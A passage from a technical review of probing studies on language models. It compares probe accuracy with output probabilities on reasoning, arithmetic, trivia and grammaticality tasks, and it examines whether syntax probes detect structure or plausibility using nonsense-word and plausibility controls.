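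Thresholds also transferred poorly between wordings whose average margins differed a lot. This suggests that a researcher studying garden-path sentences should set the boundary between "was" and a comma separately for each type of sentence, using unambiguous items of that type.

### Three regimes and the controls behind them

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are uninformative. In miscalibration, the model's output margin ranks the items well but stays on one side of the threshold. In misalignment, which they also call concealment, a probe ranks the items well but the margin does not. In absence, neither ranks them well. Shifting the threshold can repair only miscalibration. Repairing misalignment requires access to the model's internals.

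A high probe AUC is evidence for one of the first two regimes only if the probe detects the property in question. Here the property was whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but a conclusion can also look implausible by itself. A probe trained on hidden states from prompts without the premises still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present. Supplying the wrong premises gave 0.828. Much of the probe's success therefore came from the candidate conclusion alone.

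The candidate-only probe had an AUC of 0.933 on negated conclusions, so negation was easy to detect without the premises. When the edit instead swapped the roles of two things, that probe's AUC fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises scored 0.915. The role swaps are therefore better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with its premises. A similar control for a parse probe would remove "After the politician arrived" and leave "the bill".

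Their second task removed plausibility as a clue. An ant makes a series of moves from a starting point on a grid, and the model has to say whether a given final position is correct. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so right and wrong positions had the same distribution. A candidate-only probe scored exactly 0.500.

On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe had 0.581. The paper interprets these scores as a sign that the model has no hidden answer on these paths, which shows that the method does not find hidden answers everywhere. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

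The threshold explanation fits the short paths less well than the logic problems. The part of the margin's AUC above 0.5 was 83% of the probe's on the logic problems, but only 43% on the short paths. So most of the information the probe decoded about the ant's position had not reached the two answer tokens.

The three regimes do not include two of the four causes, a wrong probe and badly chosen tokens. These were less of a concern there because the labels were exact and the prompt named the answer tokens. Both remain possible for a garden-path fragment, because the probe was trained on newspaper text and the experimenter chose the token "was".

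### Evidence that models hold more than they output

Earlier studies had drawn stronger conclusions from similar gaps. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four language models answer questions freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes worked best on the hidden states of the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on output logits and 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

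Using the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question improved accuracy on all three datasets. In some of the categories where the model rarely or only sometimes gave the right answer, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. Part of that gain is due to selection, since any other method has a lot of room to do better on questions the model mostly gets wrong. Selection does not explain the improvement across all questions.

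Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a formal definition. For a question with a set $\Omega$ of pairs, each consisting of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect one $\tilde{a}$, a scoring method $S$ gets the score

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(\tilde{a})\right]$$

$K$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal states has a clearly higher average $K$ than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

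One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
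| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, but it gives none of them a probability above 0.5, so the usual cutoff would reject all six. A lower cutoff would separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

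Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's average $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

### Is it in the answer, the question or the model?

The debate over these results is partly about what the probes detect. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, probes again seemed to predict correctness, but so did a simple classifier that used only ten features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete. With the 4B model, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, against 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which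 anyone can recognise from the text alone.

That objection is weaker for trivia. "Portland" is as complete an answer as "Hartford", so it should be hard to tell which is right from length and format alone. A study of free-text answers still ought to report a baseline that uses only those features.

A probe can also predict failure from features of the question alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that if the questions a model fails are mostly about recent events, a probe can predict failure by detecting a recent date. It compares probes with a baseline classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its year, subject area, length and keywords, and attributes only the improvement over that baseline to the hidden states.

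*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding baseline, the hidden states of a different model. The researchers probed states at the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Another model's states usually predicted this about as well as its own. However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, which could hide anything specific to one of them. On the factual questions where only one model was right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%. On mathematics questions, they had no advantage even when only one model was right.

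These objections apply mainly to probes that predict whether a model will succeed on a question. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty could not explain the ranking. Orgad and colleagues chose among 30 answers to the same question, so difficulty could not explain their result either.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. For example, a model may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", but also wrongly give "Chicago" as the city where he was born. Both answers draw on a strong association between Obama and Chicago.

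They separated errors based on a strong association with the subject from errors without one. For LLaMA-3-8B, detection methods distinguished the unassociated errors from correct answers with AUCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for the association-based errors. Only 16% of the errors were association-based, so a detector could fail on them and still score well overall. The share was 29% among the most popular subjects.

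Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. An error counted as association-based if blocking the model's attention to the subject changed its output at least as much as it did for a typical correct answer. Such errors would therefore be expected to resemble correct answers internally, but the resemblance also appeared in parts of the model that the definition did not use.

For parse probes, the equivalent of a strong association is a verb and noun that often occur together. A probe that gives "signed the bill" a high link probability may have detected that familiar pairing rather than the structure of the sentence.

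### What a threshold can and cannot explain

A bad threshold cannot account for the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because adding a constant to every score leaves $K$ unchanged, just as it leaves the AUC unchanged. Their probe also did better than the model's probability of "True". If a model gives almost all its probability to "True" and "False", the probability of "True" rises steadily with the logit margin between them, so both measures rank answers in nearly the same order.

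The probe did have the advantage of training on labelled answers to questions about the same four relations as the test, such as who manufactures a product or who wrote a book, while the model judged the answers without such training. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested how much this matters for an older model, GPT2-XL. After they fine-tuned the model on questions with correct answers, asking it directly beat probing the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets, but the probe was ahead by 1.7 points on the third.

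Liu and colleagues also sorted disagreements by confidence. On most datasets, when the probe and the output disagreed, at least one of them was usually uncertain, and the probe's advantage came largely from better calibration. The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where GPT-J's answers were 50.4% accurate and the probe's were 71.0% accurate. If the statements were evenly balanced, a model that gave nearly the same answer every time would also score close to 50%. A bad threshold between "true" and "false" may therefore have produced many of the cases where the model seemed to "know" better than it answered. Liu and colleagues suspected that better prompts would change the CREAK results.

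In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), Park, Pyun and Jo argue that the disagreement has a deeper cause than a threshold. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the first probe was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the models. On most tests of academic knowledge, the difference was close to zero. The two probes' directions in the hidden states grew further apart and became almost perpendicular in the later layers.

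A model may use the right information even when the directions are perpendicular. In the larger models that Villuri and colleagues studied, the readout direction was still about 75 degrees from the line between the average hidden states for valid and invalid conclusions. Yet in the 4B model, it separated the two groups as well as the best direction a probe could find. In a space with thousands of dimensions, directions that are far apart can produce similar rankings, depending on how the hidden states vary.

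Park and colleagues have a reply to this. They also edited the hidden states to bring the two directions into agreement, and the models' answers improved. This shows that the edited direction affects the output. But the edit transfers the first probe's prediction into the part of the hidden state that determines the answer, so it should improve the answers whenever the probe is more accurate than the model, whatever originally caused the two to disagree.

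Some of the results look like a threshold problem. In BBQ, a test of social bias, "undetermined" is the correct option for about half of the questions. Llama chose it in only 13 to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38 to 51%. A general reluctance to choose one option is the multiple-choice equivalent of a misplaced threshold. Comparing option scores after correcting for that reluctance would show how much of the gap between Llama and the probes remains.

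### Separate probes for the model's sum and the correct sum

Arithmetic is a useful test because each problem has one correct answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B additions such as 327 + 471 and recorded its hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. Both sets were more than 90% accurate in the last layers.

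The model was wrong on half of the problems in the dataset, so a probe that detected only the model's own answer would have been right about the true sum around half the time. The second set of probes must have used information other than the model's answer.

That could be the two numbers being added, in which case the probes might have learned to add them. The first digits alone would not be enough for accuracy above 90%. In 327 + 471, these are 3 and 4, so the sum begins with 7 or, if there is a carry, with 8. A carry happens about half the time, so the probes would also need information about the remaining digits.

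Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were adding the digits themselves. At layer 5, probes could read every digit of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, but they could not predict the sum well until much deeper in the model. If they had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded at layer 5 too. This is good evidence that they weren't, but it isn't conclusive, because digits can be harder to combine in the form they take at one layer than at another. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model fails to decode fully.

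Comparing the probe with the logits would help here too. If the correct digit usually has the second-highest logit when the model is wrong, the output already contains much of what the probe found.

The information can still help detect errors. A detector that combines both kinds predicted whether the model's first digit was right with over 90% accuracy. Detectors trained on plain additions were still about 85% accurate on steps in word problems. When Sun and colleagues used one to flag suspicious steps and prompted the model to redo them, the model corrected only up to 11.8% of the flagged errors, so it rarely used the information even on a second attempt. With most prompts, it left all the correct steps unchanged.

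### Parse probes and grammatical minimal pairs

In all of these studies, the probe does at least as well as the model's output probabilities. The large comparison of syntax probes by Agarwal and colleagues has the opposite problem, because a probe's success there indicates little about the output probabilities.

They measured the outputs on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They then applied three kinds of syntax probe to the grammatical sentences from these pairs.

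For a probe based on distances between words, differences in probe score accounted for only about 5% of the variation in pass rates between the 32 models. The relationship was statistically significant for just one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe that learned only how similar words are in meaning also predicted success on one set of grammatical tests, on irregular word forms.

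The result was much the same for individual sentences. Four of the hardest sets were used to check whether the probe found the link that mattered most, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In three of these sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60% of the items, compared with the 50% expected from two coin flips.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's outputs remain the gold standard for measuring its syntactic knowledge. That seems right for measuring what a model can do with a sentence. But their results don't show that the probes are wrong or that models don't use syntax, because probes and output tests concern different decisions. For example, an output test can compare "The pictures of the senator are old" with the same sentence using "is". A left-to-right model assigns probabilities to both verbs from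 the hidden state for "senator", before it receives a verb. The probe looks for the link between "pictures" and "are" using a hidden state computed after the model has received "are". The link can be easy to find at that point even if the model had given "is" a higher probability.

The comparison across models would also miss the role of syntax if all 32 relied on it to a similar degree, because their scores would then differ for other reasons and no correlation would appear. Changing a model's hidden states can test directly whether it relies on syntax, as Eisape and colleagues did with GPT-2. Agarwal and colleagues ran no such experiments, saying they had found no correlation to explain.

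Hanna and Mueller's unambiguous fragments avoid the mismatch in timing because the parse probe and the next-token prediction both use the hidden state of the final noun, before any later word appears. The verb determines the correct answer for both. Each type of ambiguity has 24 required links and 24 forbidden ones, so a researcher could calculate an AUC for the probe and for the logit margin on the same items and check whether they fail on the same verbs.

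## Implausible and nonsense sentences

A parse probe can return the right answer without detecting any grammatical structure. In "After the guests devoured the meal", the verb requires an object, and a meal is also something guests are likely to devour. A probe that gives a high probability to the link between "devoured" and "meal" may be responding to the verb's grammar or to how well the two words fit together in meaning. Accuracy on newspaper text doesn't show which, because newspaper sentences nearly always make sense.

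A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, plausible if it describes something that could sensibly happen, and likely if a language model gives it a high probability. These properties usually occur together, but a sentence can have one without the others. "The onion chopped the chef" is grammatical but implausible. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is plausible but ungrammatical, because the verb should be "is" to agree with "key", though people often make this mistake.

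### Why meaning predicts structure

Most people can guess from the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion", in any order, that the chef chopped the onion. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) cites an experiment in which English and Russian speakers could tell the subject of a simple clause from its object without word order or context.

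They trained probes to make the same distinction from the hidden states of BERT and GPT-2, using 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary text. They then used a probe on the embeddings, which contain no context, to divide the test nouns by whether the word alone suggested its actual role. Accuracy was high at every layer for nouns that suggested the right role. For nouns that suggested the wrong one, probes on the early layers mostly predicted that wrong role, and only probes on later layers identified the actual role.

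The early failures partly result from how the nouns were grouped, because a noun went into the second group exactly when the context-free probe got it wrong. The improvement in later layers is more informative, since it must come from the context the model adds.

An average over all nouns would have hidden this improvement. Suppose 85% of nouns have the role the word suggests, and an early-layer probe correctly classifies 95% of these but only 20% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 84%, which looks respectable even though the probe mostly recognises words.

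Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped the subject and object of real sentences, as in "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so a probe cannot identify the subject from the words alone. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns correctly in both versions. The researchers also trained new probes on text scrambled so that no word moved more than two places. Accuracy fell to near chance on nouns with an unexpected role, so rough word position was not enough to classify them.

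### Crossing structure with plausibility

The same idea works for a parse probe if we vary the verb's grammar and the noun's plausibility separately. "Devoured" requires an object and "dined" cannot take a meal as its object, although meals have as much to do with dining as with devouring. Replacing "meal" with "ladder" makes the noun a bad fit for both verbs. The imaginary probes below return these probabilities for the link between verb and noun:

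| Probe responds to | devoured the meal | devoured the ladder | dined the meal | dined the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plausibility | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

A test with only "devoured the meal" and "dined the ladder" could not tell these probes apart. The first two would both have a discrimination of 0.8, and the probe that responds to both would look best, with 0.9. With all four items, we can calculate the effect of structure, $S$, and the effect of plausibility, $C$:

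$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{\text{devoured, meal}} - p_{\text{dined, meal}}) + (p_{\text{devoured, ladder}} - p_{\text{dined, ladder}})\right]$$

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{\text{devoured, meal}} - p_{\text{devoured, ladder}}) + (p_{\text{dined, meal}} - p_{\text{dined, ladder}})\right]$$

The first probe has $S$ = 0.8 and $C$ = 0, the second has $S$ = 0 and $C$ = 0.8, and the third has $S$ = 0.6 and $C$ = 0.3.

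*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the same four-way design for logical arguments, which are valid or invalid and have plausible or implausible conclusions. Its measure of the "content effect" is 1 if a model's judgements of validity follow plausibility completely, and 0 if the two are independent.

Plausibility counts as a source of error here only because the verb determines the structure. By contrast, the deer in "While the man hunted the deer" may or may not be the object, so a model that predicts the structure from the fact that deer are common prey is using good evidence.

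### The Jabberwocky test

Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", has a clear grammatical structure but makes no sense. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed the meanings of the words as well. They named their test sentences after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

Researchers replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English web treebank with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. Each pseudoword had the grammatical form of the word it replaced, so a plural noun still looked plural. Words like "the" and "of" stayed in place. The treebank's annotation therefore still gave the correct structure of each new sentence.

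Hall Maudslay and Cotterell applied two probes, both trained only on normal sentences, to the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One was Hewitt and Manning's distance probe. The other, the perceptron probe, also estimates distances, but it is trained to recover the correct tree rather than the exact distances.

They compared the results with several baselines that have no information about how words combine. Two of these ignore the words, so each gets the same score on normal and Jabberwocky sentences. The Path baseline links every word to its neighbour, and the Majority baseline returns a tree built from the most common links in training sentences of the same length. Another baseline gives the probe a vector for each word and its position, computed without the rest of the sentence.

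Every probe did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences. On average, the share of correct links the perceptron probe found fell by 15.4 percentage points. The probe still beat the baselines, and with BERT it led the word-and-position baseline by 20.4 points.

The distance probe started with a smaller lead and lost most of it on Jabberwocky sentences. Its score is the rank correlation between estimated and true distances. BERT's lead over the Majority baseline fell from 0.078 on normal sentences to 0.037 on Jabberwocky sentences, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking neighbouring words.

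Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes use meaning to predict structure, and that nobody should cite such probes as evidence that a model knows syntax. They drew no conclusions about the models, since the weakness could lie in the probes. They thought a fair test of the models would require also training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they didn't have enough pseudowords.

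They also warn that undirected, unlabelled trees are a thin version of syntax. Five words can form only 125 such trees, some of them much more common than others, so a probe can do fairly well by knowing which trees are common. With directions and 36 types of link, the number of possible trees is

$$5 \times 5^{3} \times 36^{4} \approx 1.05 \text{ billion}$$

The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the probes depend on familiar words, but the pseudowords may have removed more than meaning. A real verb also provides grammatical information that a made-up verb doesn't, such as which phrases it needs. "Put", for example, needs an object and a place. A probe that used this information would lose accuracy on Jabberwocky sentences even if it ignored plausibility.

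Nonsense verbs are a problem for garden-path items, because the correct analysis depends on the verb. "After the politician blicked the bill" may or may not require a link between "blicked" and "bill", since "blicked" might not take an object. A researcher could replace the noun instead, as in "After the politician rejected the blick", where the link between verb and noun is still required. Even this is risky after "arrived", because "the blick" could be a period of time that modifies the verb.

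### Nonsense made of real words

Researchers can avoid unknown words by putting real words in sentences where they don't belong. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) uses probes that predict phrases instead of links between words. One probe identifies the smallest phrase, such as a noun phrase, that contains two given words. Another predicts whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase, or forms one by itself. A third makes the same prediction and also names the type of phrase.

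Arps and colleagues altered the Penn Treebank by replacing a third or two thirds of the words. Each replacement had occurred elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. One result begins "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills". They trained linear probes on the original and the altered text. These are the accuracies for RoBERTa:

| Words replaced in training text | Words replaced in test text | Smallest shared phrase | Phrase boundaries | Boundaries and phrase type |
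|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.4% | 95.9% | 90.7% |
| One third | None | 81.0% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| One third | One third | 78.9% | 92.7% | 86.1% |
| Two thirds | None | 78.6% | 93.6% | 85.3% |
| Two thirds | Two thirds | 73.7% | 90.2% | 81.5% |

Accuracy stayed fairly high even when two thirds of the words were out of place. Arps and colleagues infer that the models represent phrase structure separately from meaning, at least in part. The most important features for a probe trained on altered text were also largely different from those for a probe trained on the original.

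The last two rows show the same probes tested on different text. They scored higher on normal sentences than on nonsense, even though they were trained on nonsense, so unfamiliarity can't explain their lower scores on nonsense. Arps and colleagues suggest that the probes may still rely on meaning, or that some altered sentences are ungrammatical. RoBERTa's hidden states may also represent structure less clearly when the words don't fit together, since RoBERTa was trained on normal text.

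Arps and colleagues note that their losses were smaller than in the Jabberwocky test, and point out that RoBERTa already knew the words they used. But the two studies also differ in what the probes were trained on. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested probes trained on normal text, whereas every probe that Arps and colleagues tested on nonsense had also trained on nonsense.

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) closes this gap and also addresses the suspicion that many nonsense sentences are ungrammatical. It replaces only content words, again with words from the same grammatical context, and adds rules for each language. For example, if "bicycle" replaces "apple", "an" becomes "a".

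Annotators compared these sentences with the output of a 2018 method that matches words only by part of speech and form. They rated 78% of the new English sentences as grammatical, but only 36% of the older method's. In German, the figures were 73% and 10%. The samples were small, with 39 English sentences and 153 German ones, but the difference is large. A test on mostly ungrammatical sentences has no reliable answer key, so a drop in a probe's accuracy there is weak evidence about whether the probe relies on meaning.

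On the better sentences, probes trained on normal text lost much less than in the Jabberwocky test. The scores below are the percentage of words for which the probe found the right head:

| Model | Language | Normal sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | English | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTa | English | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| mGPT | English | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | English | 53.1 | 49.5 |
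| mGPT | Arabic | 59.5 | 46.9 |

The results aren't directly comparable with the Jabberwocky study's because the probes, metrics and model sizes differ. Still, the small losses suggest that much of the Jabberwocky drop came from the unknown words rather than the lack of a sensible overall meaning.

mGPT and GPT-2 process text from left to right, as Pythia-70m does. Arps and colleagues attribute the weaker results of such models to missing context, because a word's hidden state cannot reflect a head that comes later. In five languages, mGPT also lost more accuracy on nonsense than mBERT did, perhaps because a model with less context has to rely more on what the words suggest.

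In web text, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a word's surprisal, unlike distance or deep nesting, had little or no effect on whether their probes found its links. They expect probes to transfer better to nonsense than to sentences with distant or deeply nested links. But a word can be surprising in a sensible sentence, for example because it is a rare name, so probes that are little affected by surprisal could still do poorly on nonsense.

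### A grammaticality probe and string probability

Probes for grammaticality face the same confound, since most ungrammatical sentences are also unlikely. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a probe can separate ungrammaticality from low probability. Its linear probe gives each sentence one score, based on the hidden state of the last token.

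They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and from books, and damaged each one by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five consecutive words. They used the originals as grammatical examples and the damaged versions as ungrammatical ones. Claude Opus 4.6 checked a sample of 5,000 damaged sentences and classified about 94% of them as unacceptable.

The ungrammatical sentences in these training data, such as one with a random "fringe" in the middle, are also improbable and hard to make sense of. A probe trained on these data could learn to detect any of these properties, so tests on other sentences are needed to show what it learned.

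Wang and colleagues compared the probe's scores with the probability the model gives to a string, which is a poor measure of grammaticality because it depends heavily on length. They illustrate the problem with the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" and a grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. They report that GPT-2 gives the grammatical sentence 146 trillion times the probability of the other, but they almost certainly swapped the two, because their argument works only if the ungrammatical sentence is more probable. The grammatical sentence has 18 words and the other has nine. A factor of 146 trillion is about 47 bits, or roughly 5 bits for each extra word, so length could account for all of it.

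To reduce the effect of length, they averaged the log probability over the $T$ tokens of the sentence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

They ran the comparison on six models and three collections of sentences with known grammaticality. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, given as 95% confidence intervals, are typical:

| Test | String probability | Probe |
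|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within matched pairs | 78% | 84–85% |
| BLiMP, AUC over all sentences | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

String probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much better within matched pairs than across unrelated sentences. The two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so most influences on probability other than grammaticality cancel out. Across unrelated sentences, a grammatical one with rare words can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical one with common words. The probe's advantage over string probability was larger across unrelated sentences, although its AUC of 0.76 means it still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong.

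In all six models, string probability was more accurate than the probe on BLiMP pairs that test ellipsis and on those that test whether words like "themselves" match the noun they refer to.

Wang and colleagues then used pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is more plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The order reversed on these pairs, with the probe doing substantially worse than string probability. This is the best evidence that the probe had learned more than how odd a sentence is, because an oddness detector should have done well on both kinds of test. However, the probe's lower score shows only that it is less sensitive to plausibility than string probability is. A probe that ignored plausibility completely would have an AUC of 0.5 on these pairs.

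The rank correlation between probe scores and log probabilities ranged from 0.089 to 0.47, depending on the model and the collection. Even at 0.47, one ranking explains only about 22% of the variation in the other, so the probe does not simply reproduce string probability.

The grammaticality probe could still rely partly on likelihood. A second linear probe predicted the average log probability from the hidden states and explained 51 to 73% of its variation, so much of this information is available to the grammaticality probe. Adding the log probability as an extra input did not consistently improve the grammaticality probe's scores. This could mean that likelihood adds nothing useful or that the probe could already get the useful information from the hidden states.

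Probes trained on English also worked on other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUC was 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for string probability, and 0.70 on Italian sentences, compared with 0.56. The probe can't have achieved this by memorising which English words go together.

### A grammaticality direction in 25 models

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested plausibility and likelihood more directly. They studied 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, and chose one of the simplest possible probes. It uses the difference between the average hidden state $\mu_1$ of grammatical sentences and the average $\mu_0$ of ungrammatical ones:

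$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0 \qquad P(\text{grammatical}) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} x)$$

where $x$ is the hidden state of the sentence being tested, taken from the model's last layer. A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points.

The probe was fitted to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested on the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP. It succeeded on 13% of the sets with the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94% with Qwen3-14B.

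Next they fitted probes to individual sets and tested them at the word before the error. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes", so the hidden state for "dogs" cannot reflect it. A probe that predicted grammaticality from "dogs" would have to rely on an accidental difference between the two classes. None of the models showed sensitivity at the word before the error, but all of them did at the error itself and at the end of the sentence. This control is a useful complement to sentences on which a probe should succeed, because the property is known to be absent.

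To separate grammaticality from likelihood, one experiment used ungrammatical training sentences from the most probable 20% and grammatical ones from the least probable 20%. A probe that had learned only likelihood from these examples would label likely sentences ungrammatical, and should do no better than chance on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy hardly changed, falling by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. Choosing training sentences the other way, so that likelihood and grammaticality agreed, also lowered accuracy in some models, by up to 2.61 points.

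These drops are small, but the probes weren't very accurate without them. In the five strongest models, successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, or 16.6 points above guessing. A drop of 3.19 points would remove about a fifth of that advantage. In some models, the probes may therefore rely slightly on likelihood, but it can't be the main thing they detect.

### Transfer to plausibility and truth

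If the probes detect a general sense that something is wrong with a sentence, they should also distinguish plausible from implausible events and true statements from false ones. Li and Kim tested this on 26 sets of sentences that differ in such properties. Averaged over the models, 11.2% of the grammaticality probes succeeded on these sets, and 11.5% of the probes fitted to these sets succeeded on grammaticality. Probes fitted to one set of grammatical contrasts and tested on another had a success rate of 55.9%.

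The overlap was much smaller than the agreement among grammatical contrasts, and most of it came from a few of the 26 sets. The others showed almost no transfer.

The SCaMP benchmark has a plausible and an implausible version of each grammatical contrast. In the implausible version, both the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentences combine verbs with unsuitable nouns. Probes fitted to the plausible version lost an average of only 1.06 points on the implausible one, and 4.34 points in the worst case. Of the probes that succeeded on a plausible set, 90% also succeeded on its implausible counterpart.

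Li and Kim reason that a probe for general acceptability should fail here, because every sentence in the implausible version is unacceptable. This argument depends on which average they subtracted from the hidden states before probing. Suppose a probe adds one point for good grammar and one for plausibility. Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences then score 2 and 1 in the plausible version, and 1 and 0 in the implausible one. If each version is centred on its own average, the scores become +0.5 and −0.5 in both, and accuracy doesn't change. The small drop in accuracy alone therefore can't rule out a mixed probe. The weak transfer to plausibility is better evidence against one, because a probe that added points for plausibility should have succeeded more often on the plausibility sets.

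Their last test removes the shared part. If $\phi$ is the direction that separates plausible from implausible sentences, the part of $\theta$ that does not point along $\phi$ is

$$\theta_{\phi} = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\, \phi$$

If $\theta = (4, 1)$ and $\phi = (0, 2)$, removing the component of $\theta$ along $\phi$ leaves $(4, 0)$. Li and Kim call this operation boundary tilting. They removed the average direction of all 26 other sets and, in a separate run, the single direction most similar to $\theta$. The grammaticality probes worked about as well as before in both cases. The probes failed when they instead removed the average of 26 grammaticality directions, so the operation can destroy the signal when it removes the right direction.

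This shows that the probes don't depend on the removed directions. But a model may represent plausibility along several directions, and removing one would leave the rest.

Whether Li and Kim's probe was more accurate than string probability depended on model size. Within matched pairs, the probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate in small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in large ones. Wang and colleagues' probe did better overall, possibly because they chose the best layer for each model and used a trained classifier. In Li and Kim's results, some grammatical contrasts were easier to detect with the probe in nearly all models, and others with string probability. Li and Kim recommend using both measures and conclude that relying on probabilities alone may underestimate what a model represents. They have not yet tested their probes on nonsense words.

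Li and Kim's results also don't carry over directly to parse probes, because a model could represent that a sentence is faulty without representing which words belong together. They say the connection between the two has not yet been established.

### Plausible objects in garden-path sentences

People rely on plausibility too. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) varied how plausible the object was in garden-path sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The implausible version has "the child" instead of "the deer". They also rearranged each sentence to remove the garden path, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted."

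GPT-4 rated the plausibility of each version, and they kept only pairs that differed by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. They then asked people and language models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and counted "no" as correct. People answered correctly this often:

| | Plausible object | Implausible object |
|---|---|---|
| Garden-path order | 13% | 48% |
| Rearranged | 20% | 56% |

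Changing the noun had a much larger effect than removing the garden path. Many language models showed the same pattern. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the garden-path versions rose from 15% to 36% when the object was implausible.

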